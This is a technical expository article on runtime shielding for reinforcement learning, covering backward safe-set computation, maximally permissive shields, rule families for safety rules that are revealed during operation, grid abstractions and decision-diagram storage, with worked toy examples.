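# Runtime shielding for reinforcement learning when the safety rule is not fully known in advance

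## What a shield does, and why a fixed safety rule is not enough

Runtime shielding keeps a machine-learned controller within a safety rule while it operates. A shield is a program that sits between the controller and the machine it steers, such as a robot, drone or car. When the controller proposes an action, the shield passes it on if it is safe and replaces it otherwise. Engineers compute the shield beforehand from a precise statement of the rule and a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings. They can then prove that the shielded machine will never break the rule, provided the model is right. The proof assumes nothing about the controller, so it holds even for a badly trained one. Most shields are static, meaning they enforce a single rule that their designers fixed in advance. Shielding is harder when part of the rule becomes known only after the machine has started to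 move.

These controllers usually come from reinforcement learning, in which a program, the agent, tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually settles on a policy, a way of choosing actions that earns a high total reward. Because the agent learns what an action does mainly by taking it, some of its actions will be harmful. Designers can subtract reward for every accident, but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) points out that this does not guarantee safety, even once the agent has stopped exploring and acts on the best knowledge it has. Designers can also try to prove that the trained neural network is safe. According to *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025), most methods for doing so either cannot handle networks of realistic size or cover only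 a limited stretch of time, and they need the network's internal parameters, which an outside supplier may not hand over. A shield treats the agent as an untrusted source of actions and does not need access to its internals.

### The system and the rule

The model describes the machine at discrete moments. Its condition at one moment is the state x, which for a car might hold position and speed. The controller picks an action u, the surroundings contribute a disturbance w, such as a gust of wind, and the next state is

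x' = f(x, u, w).

The designers know the function f and the range of w, but not the value that w will take. They write the safety rule as a set G of acceptable states, called the safe set, which the machine must never leave.

The rule "never leave G" covers more than walls and cliffs. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, trained a robot in a grid world where it must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The robot's position alone does not determine whether it has broken this rule. Adding a count of consecutive steps on the bomb to the state turns the rule into another set of forbidden states.

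Shields with absolute guarantees count an action as safe only if the controller can still stay in G afterwards, whatever disturbances occur. Koenighofer and colleagues concede that this may be overly conservative, since rare events count as much as common ones.

### Why looking one step ahead fails

The simplest shield, which blocks only actions that might lead outside G at the next step, fails because momentum, delays and commitments can make a violation unavoidable well before it happens. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge.

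Their hot-water tank is a numerical example of the same problem. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, the outflow is between 0 and 1 litre a second, and after every switch the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Suppose the tank contains 95 litres and the controller proposes to open the valve. A second later the level will be at most 97 litres, so a one-step check allows the action. But the valve must then stay open for two more seconds, in which the level may rise to 99 and then 101 litres, and the controller cannot prevent the overflow.

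### Working backwards from the safe set

The remedy is to compute, before operation, the states from which the controller can stay safe indefinitely. For any set of states S, let CPre(S) be the set of states x for which some action u ensures that f(x, u, w) lies in S for every possible disturbance w. The same action must work against all disturbances because the controller chooses u before w occurs.

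1. Start with all the safe states: S₀ = G.
2. Keep only those states that have an action whose every possible successor is still in the set: S₁ = S₀ ∩ CPre(S₀).
3. Do the same again with the smaller set, so that Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ∩ CPre(Sₖ). A state that survived an earlier round may drop out now, because the successor it depended on has gone.
4. Stop when a round removes nothing.

The remaining set is the shield's domain D, the states from which it can guarantee safety forever. Every state in D has an action that keeps the machine in D whatever the disturbance, so the machine can stay there indefinitely. From any state removed in an earlier round, disturbances can force the machine out of G in finitely many steps, whatever actions it takes. D is a fixed point, meaning that another round would leave it unchanged.

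The procedure must end if there are finitely many states, because every round except the last removes at least one state. Real positions and speeds vary continuously, so Corsi and colleagues run the procedure on an abstraction, a finite grid model that includes every possible behaviour of the real system. Safety guarantees for the grid also hold for the real system, but the domain computed on the grid may be smaller than the true one.

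In the tank, the state must include the level, the valve setting and how many more seconds that setting is compulsory. With levels counted in whole litres, the first round removes the states in which the valve must stay open for at least one more second and the tank holds 98 litres or more. The second round removes those in which the valve must stay open for at least two more seconds and the tank holds 96 litres or more. Opening the valve can now lead into a removed state at 94 litres but not at 93. This matches the shield that Alshiekh and colleagues computed, which forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. When the water runs low, their shield opens the valve and holds it open until the level reaches 4 litres.

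Koenighofer and colleagues do the same calculation in reverse, starting with the unsafe states and repeatedly adding any state from which the environment can move the agent into the unsafe set, whatever action the agent takes. In their example, a delivery drone flies among buildings in a south-west wind. From one cell, heading either north or east can end in a collision if the wind diverts the drone, so the first round adds that cell to the set. Two more rounds add cells from which the drone can be forced into the set. The calculation time grows in proportion to the number of states and transitions in the model.

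### From the domain to the shield

A controller, for this purpose, is a function that gives for each state the set of actions it allows. The domain yields one directly. For every x in D, let

C*(x) = { u : f(x, u, w) ∈ D for every w }.

C* is maximally permissive, meaning that it allows every action that some safe controller could allow. Suppose another controller keeps the machine in G forever and allows u in state x. It must be able to keep the machine safe from every state that u might lead to. Those states survive every round of the computation, so they lie in D, and C* allows u as well. C* also has no dead ends, meaning that every state in its domain has at least one allowed action.

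Some rules have no most permissive controller. For example, if a car must set off eventually, it may wait any finite number of steps, but a controller that always allows waiting also allows the car to wait forever. Safety rules do not have this problem because any violation happens at a definite moment.

The shield S* follows from C* in one line:

S*(x, u) = u if u ∈ C*(x), and otherwise some u' ∈ C*(x).

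Corsi and colleagues prove that every minimally intervening shield has this form. "Minimally intervening" means that the shield replaces an action only if some disturbance could otherwise carry the machine out of D. The result follows because a shield that passed an action outside C*(x) would put the guarantee at risk, and one that replaced an action inside C*(x) would intervene unnecessarily.

The formula does not specify which u' to take. Corsi and colleagues pick the allowed action closest to the proposed one in Euclidean distance, but they note that this does not guarantee good long-term performance. Choosing the best replacement is still an open problem. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one.

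### A road with ten states

A toy road with two lanes, L and R, and five columns, 0 to 4, is small enough to work through by hand. L2 stands for lane L at column 2. The action "keep" moves the car one column forward in its lane, and "cross" moves it one column forward into the other lane. "Wait" leaves the car where it is and is available only at column 0. Column 4 is a safe end where the car stays. The road has no disturbances, so each action leads to exactly one next state.

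Rule A forbids L3, where a lorry has broken down, say. The safe set is the other nine states, and the computation starts from them. At L2, "keep" leads to L3, but "cross" leads to R3, so L2 stays in the set. At R2, "cross" leads to L3, but "keep" leads to R3, so R2 stays too. None of the other seven states has an action that leads to L3. The first round removes nothing, and the domain is nine of the ten states. These are the actions that the shield for rule A allows:

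| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane L | wait, keep, cross | keep, cross | cross | forbidden | stay |
| Lane R | wait, keep, cross | keep, cross | keep | keep, cross | stay |

The shield blocks only two actions, "keep" at L2 and "cross" at R2. A controller that never proposes either would behave the same with or without the shield.

On this road the domain happens to equal the safe set, so a one-step check would be enough. That changes if a barrier stops cars at L2 from crossing. The only action left at L2 then leads to L3, so the first round removes L2 even though rule A does not forbid it. The second round removes nothing more, because a car at L1 can still cross to R2. The domain shrinks to eight states, and the shield has to intervene earlier, blocking "keep" at L1 and "cross" at R1.

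### Shielding during training and after it

A shield can operate while the agent trains, after training, or both. The terms "pre-shielding" and "post-shielding" have two meanings in the literature. Corsi and colleagues use "pre-shielding" for shielding during training and "post-shielding" for shielding in deployment. For Koenighofer and colleagues, a pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, and a post-shield corrects the agent's choice after it is made.

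During training, a shield prevents accidents and often speeds up learning, because the agent spends no time in unsafe situations and gathers more experience in safe ones. Koenighofer and colleagues trained an agent to deliver packages by drone in a grid shared with a second drone, which they modelled as actively trying to collide with it. Over five runs, the shielded agent never violated the safety rule and converged in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent took. The unshielded agent eventually reached a similar reward, after many collisions.

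In a second experiment, by contrast, a shield lowered the drone's final reward. Wind could push the drone off course, and the shield, which tolerated no risk, forced it onto a long detour around the buildings. Shields that tolerated a collision risk of 3 or 5 per cent within 20 steps left a shorter path open, and agents trained with them learned faster and earned more reward than agents trained with the zero-risk shield or with no shield.

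When a shield replaces an action, the designer must decide which action gets credit for the reward that follows. Alshiekh and colleagues tried punishing the agent for proposing the unsafe action and, separately, crediting that action with the reward the replacement earned. In a grid of 15 by 9 cells with a moving opponent, the agent found the best path only when it submitted a ranking of three actions and received no punishment for corrections. Neither scheme ensures that the finished policy avoids unsafe proposals, so the shield has to stay on after training.

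Learning algorithms that converge in an ordinary environment also converge under a shield, because the shield and the environment together form another environment of the same mathematical kind. This argument assumes that the shield's corrections stay fixed over time. If the safety rule changes halfway through training, the shield changes with it, and the argument no longer applies as it stands.

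After training, the policy is fixed, so a shield cannot disrupt its convergence. The shield can correct an agent that has no information about the shield, whoever built the agent. But the agent cannot adapt to the corrections, and it may perform its task poorly where they are frequent. Corsi and colleagues apply shields after training in their work on changing rules, though they note that shields also work during training.

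### From circuits to learned controllers

Shields began in hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) attached a shield to a circuit to correct its outputs at run time, and tested the method on two hardware benchmarks. They argued that a complex system has only a few critical properties, that these are fairly easy to write down, and that a shield needs to handle only those. Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning two years later. Their shields for grid worlds and a simulated car took about two seconds or less to compute. The car, which learned with a neural network, never crashed with a shield but was still crashing at the end of the simulation without one.

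Current practice follows this pattern. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a software library that connects shield computation to the standard Python tools for reinforcement learning. TempestPy computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and then either masks the risky actions or replaces them. In a test on slippery ground beside lava, the unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training, while shielded agents had only a few accidents. Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge that shielding has seen limited use in reinforcement learning, partly because someone has to write the model, and that their tool so far handles only small state spaces.

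TempestPy's shields can enforce absolute rules or tolerate a set level of risk. But Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can both keep the probability of a violation below a threshold and allow every safe policy. Their counterexample has two branches with one risky action in each. A policy that takes the risk in one branch stays within the threshold of 0.5, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to fail. The shield's decision depends only on the branch the agent has reached. If it allows the risky action there, it also allows the policy that fails, but if it blocks the action, it interferes with a safe policy. This conflict does not arise with absolute rules, which are the only rules handled by the method of Corsi and colleagues, which depends on maximal permissiveness.

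### When the rule arrives late

All these constructions take the safe set G as given. Corsi and colleagues start from a case where nobody can specify G in advance, because a robot is crossing unfamiliar ground full of fixed obstacles that its sensors detect only at close range. If the designers had a complete map, they could define G as everything outside the obstacles and compute one shield. Instead, the robot has a rule only for its immediate neighbourhood, and that rule changes as the robot moves.

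Not knowing the safety rule is a different problem from not knowing how the environment behaves, which much recent work addresses. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the case where designers estimate unknown transition probabilities from samples. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield changes during training, by default every 1,000 episodes, as the estimate of the environment improves. The function f is uncertain in that work, whereas for the robot f is known and G is not. Corsi and colleagues report finding no earlier shielding method for absolute rules that change during operation. The closest methods compute a shield at run time by searching forward from the current state, and their guarantee holds only as far ahead as they search.

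Recomputing the whole shield whenever a new obstacle appears would restore the guarantee, but a moving machine may not have time to do it. Even an instant recomputation can come too late. Suppose the car on the toy road can see one column ahead and sets off with no obstacle in view. It reaches L2 and detects the lorry at L3. If the shield for rule A is ready at that moment, it blocks "keep", and the car crosses to R3. But with the barrier in place, L2 lies outside the new shield's domain, so the car would have needed that shield one step earlier.

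## Describing an unknown rule as a family of possible rules

Designers can have a shield ready in time if they know what kind of rule to expect. The robot's designers do not know where the obstacles are, but they know that each new one will be a patch of ground the robot must not enter. Corsi and colleagues use this partial knowledge to make a list of elementary rules that can be combined to form any rule that may arise.

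Let R = {G₁, …, Gₙ} be a finite list of sets of states. Elementary rule i requires the machine never to leave Gᵢ. The true rule is some selection of these requirements, all in force at once. If I is the set of selected numbers, the machine must stay in

G = ⋂ Gᵢ, taken over all i in I,

because a state is acceptable only if it lies in every selected set. Put the other way round, the forbidden states of the selected rules add up. An empty selection forbids nothing. The rule family is the set of all rules that arise in this way.

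A selection either includes or excludes each elementary rule, so n elementary rules give up to 2ⁿ rules. On the toy road, suppose rule A forbids L3 as before and rule B forbids R3. The family has four members: no restriction, A alone, B alone, and both. Under both, a car at column 1 or 2 cannot avoid column 3, so a car that has not yet passed column 3 is safe only if it waits at column 0. With one elementary rule for each of the six cells in columns 1 to 3, the family has 64 members.

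The count can be less than 2ⁿ because different selections may give the same set. For example, three speed limits of 30, 50 and 70 give only four different rules, since a car that keeps to 30 also keeps to the other two.

A dynamic shield for R is a function that maps each rule in the family to a suitable static shield. The designers know the list R when they build the dynamic shield, but the selection I becomes known only during operation.

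### The robot's map as a list of cells

The robot detects obstacles up to a distance d along each axis, so it sees a square with sides of length 2d that moves with it. Corsi and colleagues divide this square into a grid and write one elementary rule for each cell, which forbids the robot from entering that cell. Each rule also forbids a strip around the edge of the square, which matters for the handover between shields. Because the cells have fixed positions relative to the robot, the same rules apply wherever it goes.

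In the experiments, the square measures 2 by 2 units and the coarsest cells 0.1 by 0.1, which gives 20 × 20 = 400 elementary rules. The family contains 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, possible obstacle maps. That is too many to compute a shield for each, but a list of 400 elementary rules is manageable. Most of the maps, such as a perfect chequerboard of obstacles, will never occur, but including them does not lengthen the list.

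Real obstacles do not follow grid lines, so the shield approximates an obstacle of any shape by selecting the elementary rule of every cell that the obstacle touches, even at a corner. Together these cells cover the obstacle, so a robot that stays out of them cannot hit it. The approximation may also forbid free ground within these cells.

The loss can be large. With cells 0.1 units wide, a post 0.02 units wide blocks at least one whole cell, and four if it stands where four cells meet. A passage 0.15 units wide between two walls is completely blocked on the map if a grid line runs down its middle, because each wall then reaches into the cells on its side of the line. A straight passage parallel to the grid must be at least 0.2 units wide to guarantee a free row of cells.

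Smaller cells reduce this loss but lengthen the list. Cells of 0.08 give 625 elementary rules, and cells of 0.05 would give 1,600. Corsi and colleagues use the same grid for the abstraction, where smaller cells also make the shield more permissive but require more computation. Designers could instead use separate grids, keeping a fine abstraction and writing one elementary rule for each block of four cells. This would cut the list from 400 to 100 but make the map coarser. Elementary rules also do not have to be cells. In a warehouse where the only uncertainty is which of eight doors are shut, eight elementary rules cover all 256 cases. Corsi and colleagues take the list as given and leave open whether processing it in advance could speed up computation during operation.

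### What a selection from a list can express

Requirements joined by "and" fit this form by construction, but those joined by "or" do not, because intersecting sets can only remove states. Suppose a car on the toy road must either never enter L3 or never enter R2. The union of the two safe sets is the whole road, so a rule to stay inside the union would forbid nothing. Yet a car that drives through R2 and then crosses to L3 has broken both conditions. Whether the car may enter L3 depends on whether it has already been in R2, which cannot be determined from its current position.

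Designers can fix this by adding memory to the state, as with the count of steps on the bomb in the earlier grid world. Here they need only one bit, which records whether the car has visited R2. The forbidden state is then "at L3, having visited R2", and they can add the requirement to the list as a separate elementary rule. They must think of it beforehand, however, because no selection from the original list produces it.

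Other rules about the past can be handled the same way. In *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024) mention a robot that must not turn left twice in a row, so the state has to include its last action. Their method builds shields for rules about numbers. In their main example, the environment supplies a number x at each step and the controller answers with a number y. If x is below 10, the next y must be above 9, and if x is 10 or more, the current y must not exceed x. When x moves from 5 to 10, the only y that satisfies both conditions is 10, so if the controller answers 11, the shield changes it to 10.

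How much memory a rule needs depends on how far back it reaches. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, study limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) for systems whose state records only position. With time steps of length 1, the acceleration at time t is

sₜ − 2sₜ₋₁ + sₜ₋₂,

which involves three consecutive positions. A limit on the k-th derivative involves k + 1 of them. Cano and colleagues prove that a shield needs to store exactly k states, because the possible results of the proposed action supply the last one.

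Remembering past positions increases the number of states the shield must distinguish. With 100 positions, a limit on acceleration requires it to distinguish up to 10,000 pairs of positions, and a limit on jerk up to a million triples. Cano and colleagues reduce the computation by solving for the speed limit first and discarding every sequence that fails it before solving for acceleration. In a rule family, designers would also have to define all the elementary rules over the same extended state, because otherwise the rules' safe sets could not be intersected.

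The rule "eventually reach X" can't be expressed as a safe set, even if the state includes a finite memory, because no finite wait breaks the rule, as with the car that must eventually set off. "Reach column 4 within 20 steps" can be expressed as a safe set if the state includes a step counter. Rules that require progress without a deadline need a different construction.

### The rule, the dynamics and the state

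The rule family represents uncertainty about which rule applies, but it assumes that the designers know the function f and that the shield receives the true state x. Either assumption can fail, and each failure requires a different remedy.

The shield has to find out which rule applies instead of requiring every action to be safe in the worst case. That requirement works for wind because its strength has a limit. For an unknown rule, it would mean obeying all the elementary rules at once. In the robot's case, those rules together forbid every cell, so the domain would be empty.

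When the dynamics are unknown, a shield can often assume the worst case, but this restricts the system more than necessary. For example, a shield that assumes the weakest possible brakes keeps a train safe but slow. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, therefore use incoming measurements to tighten the bounds on such unknown quantities. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, compute a robust strategy for a robot whose task is fully known but whose actions have partly unpredictable outcomes.

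Better knowledge of the dynamics can only enlarge what a shield allows. Feng and colleagues formally require this, so that new knowledge of the dynamics never turns a safe state into an unsafe one. A newly discovered obstacle, however, adds a set to the intersection, which can only shrink the domain. The machine may then be outside it, like the car that detected the lorry too late.

A shield may be unable to guarantee safety when the current state is uncertain, even if the rule and the dynamics are fully known. Under rule A on the toy road, a car at column 2 whose camera cannot distinguish the lanes has no action that is safe in both lanes. The shield can still use probabilities. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) start from a shield designed for perfect perception and compute the probability that it would allow the proposed action, given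 everything observed so far. The action passes if this probability reaches a threshold β.

Scarbro and Mangal estimate the perception system's error rates from limited labelled data, so they know these rates only as intervals. The same observations are then consistent with a range of probabilities, and the shield allows an action only if it reaches the threshold for all of them. If the probability that the car is at L2 and not at R2 lies between 0.85 and 0.97, the shield allows "cross" at β = 0.8 but not at β = 0.9. The guarantee covers a limited number of steps and assumes that the true error rates lie within the estimated intervals, which they do with high probability. Scarbro and Mangal also show that a shield can be too cautious to be usable if it ignores probabilities and requires safety in every state that remains possible. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*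 (2025) offers a similar guarantee that, after any action its shield allows, there very likely exists a policy that bounds the risk for a finite number of steps.

Corsi and colleagues assume that the sensors report every obstacle within range. If a sensor misses one, the shield enforces the wrong rule from the family, and the safety proof does not cover the missed obstacle.

### Other ways to write down a rule that is not yet known

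Corsi and colleagues use "revealed" to mean that the sensors report which cells are occupied, so the applicable member of the family is known at every step. The most similar recent work is *CSF* (2026), a safety filter for programs that generate motions, in which the current context determines which of several prepared rules are active. Both methods choose from a list, but they differ in who or what supplies the selection.

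Some rules depend on a number instead. In an example that Feng and colleagues use, a train at position x must stop before a point e, which the network's scheduler assigns. The scheduler reveals the rule by sending a value for e. If v is the train's speed and B its braking power, the train can stop in time whenever

x + v²/2B ≤ e.

This single formula covers infinitely many rules, one for each value of e, which a finite list could not do. But a person has to find a formula that works for every value, and no short formula exists for an arbitrary arrangement of obstacles.

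A rule can also be given as an image. In *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025), the user supplies an image during operation that shows a situation to avoid, and a learned measure of similarity determines what else counts as unsafe.

In all these cases, someone or something eventually supplies a definite rule, but a robot that infers its task from examples may never get one. If a teacher always puts the plates on the table before the cutlery, the order may be a requirement or a coincidence. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019) therefore describes the task as a probability distribution over candidate formulas in linear temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

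A formula is either satisfied or not, but satisfying a distribution can mean several things. Shah and colleagues define four criteria:

- "Most likely" counts only the formula with the highest probability.
- "Maximum coverage" aims to satisfy as many formulas as possible, whatever their probabilities.
- "Minimum regret" adds the probability of every satisfied formula and subtracts that of every violated one.
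- "Chance constrained" does the same after dropping the least likely formulas, up to a chosen total probability.

Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020), in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, give an example with two candidate formulas. Both require the robot to place the bowl and never the fork. One, with probability 0.3, also requires the plate to come before the bowl, while the other, with probability 0.7, leaves the order open. Placing the plate first satisfies both formulas and scores 1 under minimum regret. Placing the bowl first scores only 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the robot follows the stricter formula although it is less likely.

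The criteria can also conflict. In another of the group's examples, a formula with probability 0.8 is incompatible with two others whose probabilities are 0.05 and 0.15. Maximizing coverage means satisfying the two unlikely formulas, while minimizing regret means satisfying the likely one.

The choice made a large difference when Shah and colleagues had a robot arm lay a table with eight objects. An inference program had produced 25 candidate formulas from 30 demonstrations and ranked the true one fourth most likely. The top-ranked formula lacked one of the ordering requirements, and when the robot followed it alone, 8 of 20 runs broke the true rule, as did 10,080 of 20,000 simulated runs. Minimum regret led to no violations on the robot and 3 in simulation. Using the three most likely formulas together led to only 13 violations in 20,000 simulated runs, although the true formula was not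 among them, presumably because one of them contained the missing requirement.

Considering many candidate formulas takes more computation, as does using a large rule family. In the worst case, the machine that tracks progress on all the formulas grows exponentially with their number. Because the formulas overlapped, the machine in this experiment needed only 3,025 states, compared with 193 for the top formula alone.

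These results do not provide the guarantee that a shield does, because the robot learns to maximise a score and may violate an unlikely formula that happens to be true. Requiring the robot to satisfy every candidate formula would guarantee that it satisfies the true one, provided the list contains the true formula and the candidates are compatible. For safety rules, this again means staying within the intersection of all the safe sets, which could forbid too much.

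Here the teacher reveals the rule gradually. In the 2020 work, the robot performs the task in the way whose acceptability is most uncertain, the teacher accepts or rejects the result, and the robot updates its probabilities. The method assumes that the teacher's verdicts are always correct. In a user study, the resulting distributions had an average similarity of 0.86 to the true specification, where 1 is a perfect match. The probabilities narrow but need not settle on one formula, so a shield for a single known rule may never be able to take over.

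## Before operation: computing one shield for each elementary rule

Computing a shield in advance for every rule in the robot's family would take up to 2⁴⁰⁰ computations, and computing each one only when its rule appears may take too long. Corsi and colleagues instead compute one shield for each of the 400 elementary rules before operation, and during operation they combine the shields whose rules apply. The number of advance computations therefore grows in proportion to the number of elementary rules. In the warehouse, a ninth door would add one computation but would double the number of shields needed to cover the whole family.

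This advance work, the offline phase, has two steps:

1. Build an abstraction, the finite grid model of the system. The function f does not depend on the safety rule, so one model serves the whole list.
2. For each elementary rule, mark the forbidden cells in the model, run the backward computation and store the resulting controller.

### Building the finite model

The abstraction divides the state space into cells and treats each cell as a single state. It also replaces the continuous actions with a finite sample, which for the robot includes the speeds −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4. An action u in a cell q leads to a set of possible next cells, F(q, u). This set must include every cell that the real system could reach from any point in q under any disturbance, so the abstraction does not represent the disturbance separately.

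Suppose the robot's heading stays at 0, so that it moves only along the x-axis. With time steps of 0.1 seconds and a disturbance of at most 0.01 in either direction, its next position is

x' = x + 0.1v + w, where −0.01 ≤ w ≤ 0.01.

Take the cell [0, 0.1]. At speed 0.4 the robot advances by 0.04, give or take 0.01. From the left end of the cell it gets at least as far as 0.03, and from the right end no further than 0.15. The interval [0.03, 0.15] touches two cells, so the model lists both as successors. The same calculation for all five speeds gives:

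| Speed | Possible positions after one step | Successor cells |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | [−0.05, 0.07] | left neighbour, same cell |
| −0.2 | [−0.03, 0.09] | left neighbour, same cell |
| 0 | [−0.01, 0.11] | left neighbour, same cell, right neighbour |
| 0.2 | [0.01, 0.13] | same cell, right neighbour |
| 0.4 | [0.03, 0.15] | same cell, right neighbour |

Standing still has more possible outcomes than driving, because the disturbance can push a stationary robot over either edge.

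For more complicated dynamics, designers rarely know the exact set of reachable positions, but a larger set that contains it is enough. Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, calculate where the centre of the cell goes and draw a box around that point, large enough to cover all other starting points in the cell and all disturbances. Every cell that the box touches becomes a successor. In the example, speed 0.4 moves the centre from 0.05 to 0.09, and the distance from the centre to the edge grows from 0.05 to 0.06, which again gives [0.03, 0.15].

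The successor sets grow quickly with the number of dimensions. If the heading may lie anywhere within 0.15 radians of 0, the robot can also drift sideways. Driving at speed 0.4 without turning can then lead to any of 18 cells, in a block spanning two cells along the direction of travel, three across it and three in heading.

### Solving one problem per rule

As with obstacles on the robot's map, the designers forbid every cell that the rule's forbidden region touches, so the remaining cells lie entirely within the safe set Gᵢ. The backward computation then runs as before, except that an action now counts as safe in a cell only if all the successor cells are still in the set. It ends with a domain Dᵢ, made up of whole cells, and a controller

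Cᵢ(q) = { u : F(q, u) ⊆ Dᵢ }.

Suppose rule L forbids the left neighbour of [0, 0.1], and no other obstacles are nearby. The table shows that speeds 0.2 and 0.4 avoid the left neighbour, so the shield for rule L allows only those two there and blocks the other three. If rule R forbids the right neighbour instead, its shield allows only −0.2 and −0.4. The designers compute and store the two shields separately, without considering what happens if both rules apply.

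The robot's elementary rules all include the strip around the edge of the visible square, so each of the 400 shields already keeps the robot out of one particular cell and prevents it from driving or drifting out of view.

### Why a shield for the grid works on the real system

The shield for the real system looks up the cell that contains the current state and applies the grid controller's answer for that cell. This is safe if the real system and the grid model stand in what Reissig and colleagues call a feedback refinement relation. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) puts the definition in a compact form with two conditions, which for a grid amount to the following:

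- Any action that the model offers in a cell is available to the real system at every point of that cell.
- Whenever the real system takes such an action, it ends up in one of the cells that the model lists as successors.

The robot can choose any of its speeds anywhere, so it meets the first condition. It meets the second because of how the designers built F.

The safety proof is by induction. Suppose the robot is in a cell q of the domain Dᵢ and takes an action u that the shield allows. By the definition of Cᵢ, all the cells in F(q, u) belong to Dᵢ. By the second condition, the robot's next position lies in one of those cells. The robot is therefore outside the forbidden region and again in a cell of Dᵢ, where the shield allows at least one action. The same argument applies to every later step.

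Earlier methods required only that the real system have some action to match each action in the model, and the matching action could depend on the exact position within the cell. According to Reissig and colleagues, a controller built this way needs the exact state and must include the whole finite model, which may have millions of states and billions of transitions. A feedback refinement relation requires the real system to use the same action as the model, so the controller needs to know only the cell. Reissig and colleagues also prove that this relation is necessary if every controller for the model is to work on the real system by lookup alone.

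Corsi and colleagues turn a shield for the grid into one for the real system by looking up the current cell, because changing the shield during operation leaves no time for a more elaborate translation. Other shielding tools use the same lookup, including *Uppaal Coshy* (2025), which computes shields for systems that mix continuous motion with sudden jumps, such as a bouncing ball. The tool's users can choose a different cell size for each dimension.

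### What the grid gives up

Now suppose both neighbours of [0, 0.1] are forbidden. Every row of the table includes at least one of them, so the grid model has no safe action in this cell, and the first round of the backward computation removes it. Yet a real robot can stay there forever by steering towards the middle:

- If x is at most 0.05, it drives at 0.2 and ends up between 0.01 and 0.08.
- If x is above 0.05, it drives at −0.2 and ends up between 0.02 and 0.09.

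The grid controller cannot follow this strategy because it must treat all points in a cell alike, and no single speed is safe at both ends. Halving the cell solves the problem. From [0, 0.05], speed 0.2 leads only to the two free halves, and so does speed −0.2 from [0.05, 0.1]. But the robot's state has three dimensions, so halving the cells along each one produces eight times as many cells.

The method is therefore sound but incomplete. Any shield it finds is safe on the real system, but the method may find no shield where one exists, or find one whose domain is too small. Corsi and colleagues consider this incompleteness unavoidable for a sound method, since no algorithm can solve the control problem for all nonlinear systems.

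Even where a grid shield exists, it may block safe actions. Suppose [0, 0.1] and [0.1, 0.2] are both free, with forbidden cells on either side. The grid shield allows speeds 0.2 and 0.4 in the left cell and −0.2 and −0.4 in the right one. This keeps the robot safe but never lets it stand still, even at 0.1, where the disturbance can push it at most a tenth of the way to the nearest forbidden point in one step. The best shield for this stretch would allow speed 0 anywhere between 0.01 and 0.19.

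Each elementary shield is thus maximally permissive only relative to the grid.

Successor sets that are larger than necessary also reduce permissiveness. Reissig and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated vehicle that must travel back and forth between two areas of a maze without hitting the walls. With a separate error bound for each action, the model has about 37.3 million transitions, and their program finds a controller. When they replace these bounds with a single worst-case bound for all actions, the model grows to about 43.3 million transitions and the problem becomes unsolvable. The cells are the same size in both versions, so designers can sometimes gain permissiveness by tightening the error bounds, without refining the grid.

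### Storing the shields compactly

The coarsest grid in the robot experiments has 20 × 20 positions and 21 headings, or 8,400 cells, not counting the strip around the edge. The robot has 5 speeds and 17 turning rates, which give 85 actions. A plain table for one shield would therefore need 714,000 yes-or-no entries, and tables for all 400 shields would need about 286 million. Zapreev, Verdier and Mazo (2018), in *Optimal Symbolic Controllers Determinization for BDD storage*, warn that grid controllers are too large to use on embedded processors unless designers compress them. The usual solution is to store them as binary decision diagrams, as Corsi and colleagues do.

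A binary decision diagram represents a set by a sequence of yes-or-no tests. The program numbers the rows, columns and headings in binary, so that each cell becomes a string of bits. The diagram tests one bit at a time and branches on the result until it reaches "in the set" or "not in the set". It stores identical branches only once and skips any bit that makes no difference. In a grid with 16 columns, the left half is the set of cells whose column number starts with 0, so one test describes it, however many rows and headings there are. An obstacle that fills one of the robot's 400 position cells takes at most ten tests, five for the column and five for the row, and none for the heading.

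A program can run the backward computation directly on these diagrams, without listing the cells. It intersects two sets by joining their conditions with "and". A cell survives a round if there is an action for which every successor is in the current set, and "there is" and "every" are standard operations on diagrams. If all diagrams test the bits in the same order, equal sets have identical diagrams, so the program can easily detect when a round has removed nothing.

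Sets with regular shapes compress well, but a set with no pattern may need a diagram almost as large as the table. An ordinary controller needs only one action per state, and Zapreev and colleagues treat the others as redundant. A shield has to keep every safe action, because it would unnecessarily block any that it discarded.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof holds only if the model lists every cell the robot can reach. Suppose rule L applies and the robot is at 0, beside the forbidden cell. The shield allows speed 0.2 because the robot should then end up at 0.01 or beyond. A gust that pushes it back by 0.03 instead of the assumed 0.01 leaves it at −0.01, inside the forbidden cell. The robot also ends up there if its wheels spin without moving it and the disturbance pushes it back by the assumed 0.01.

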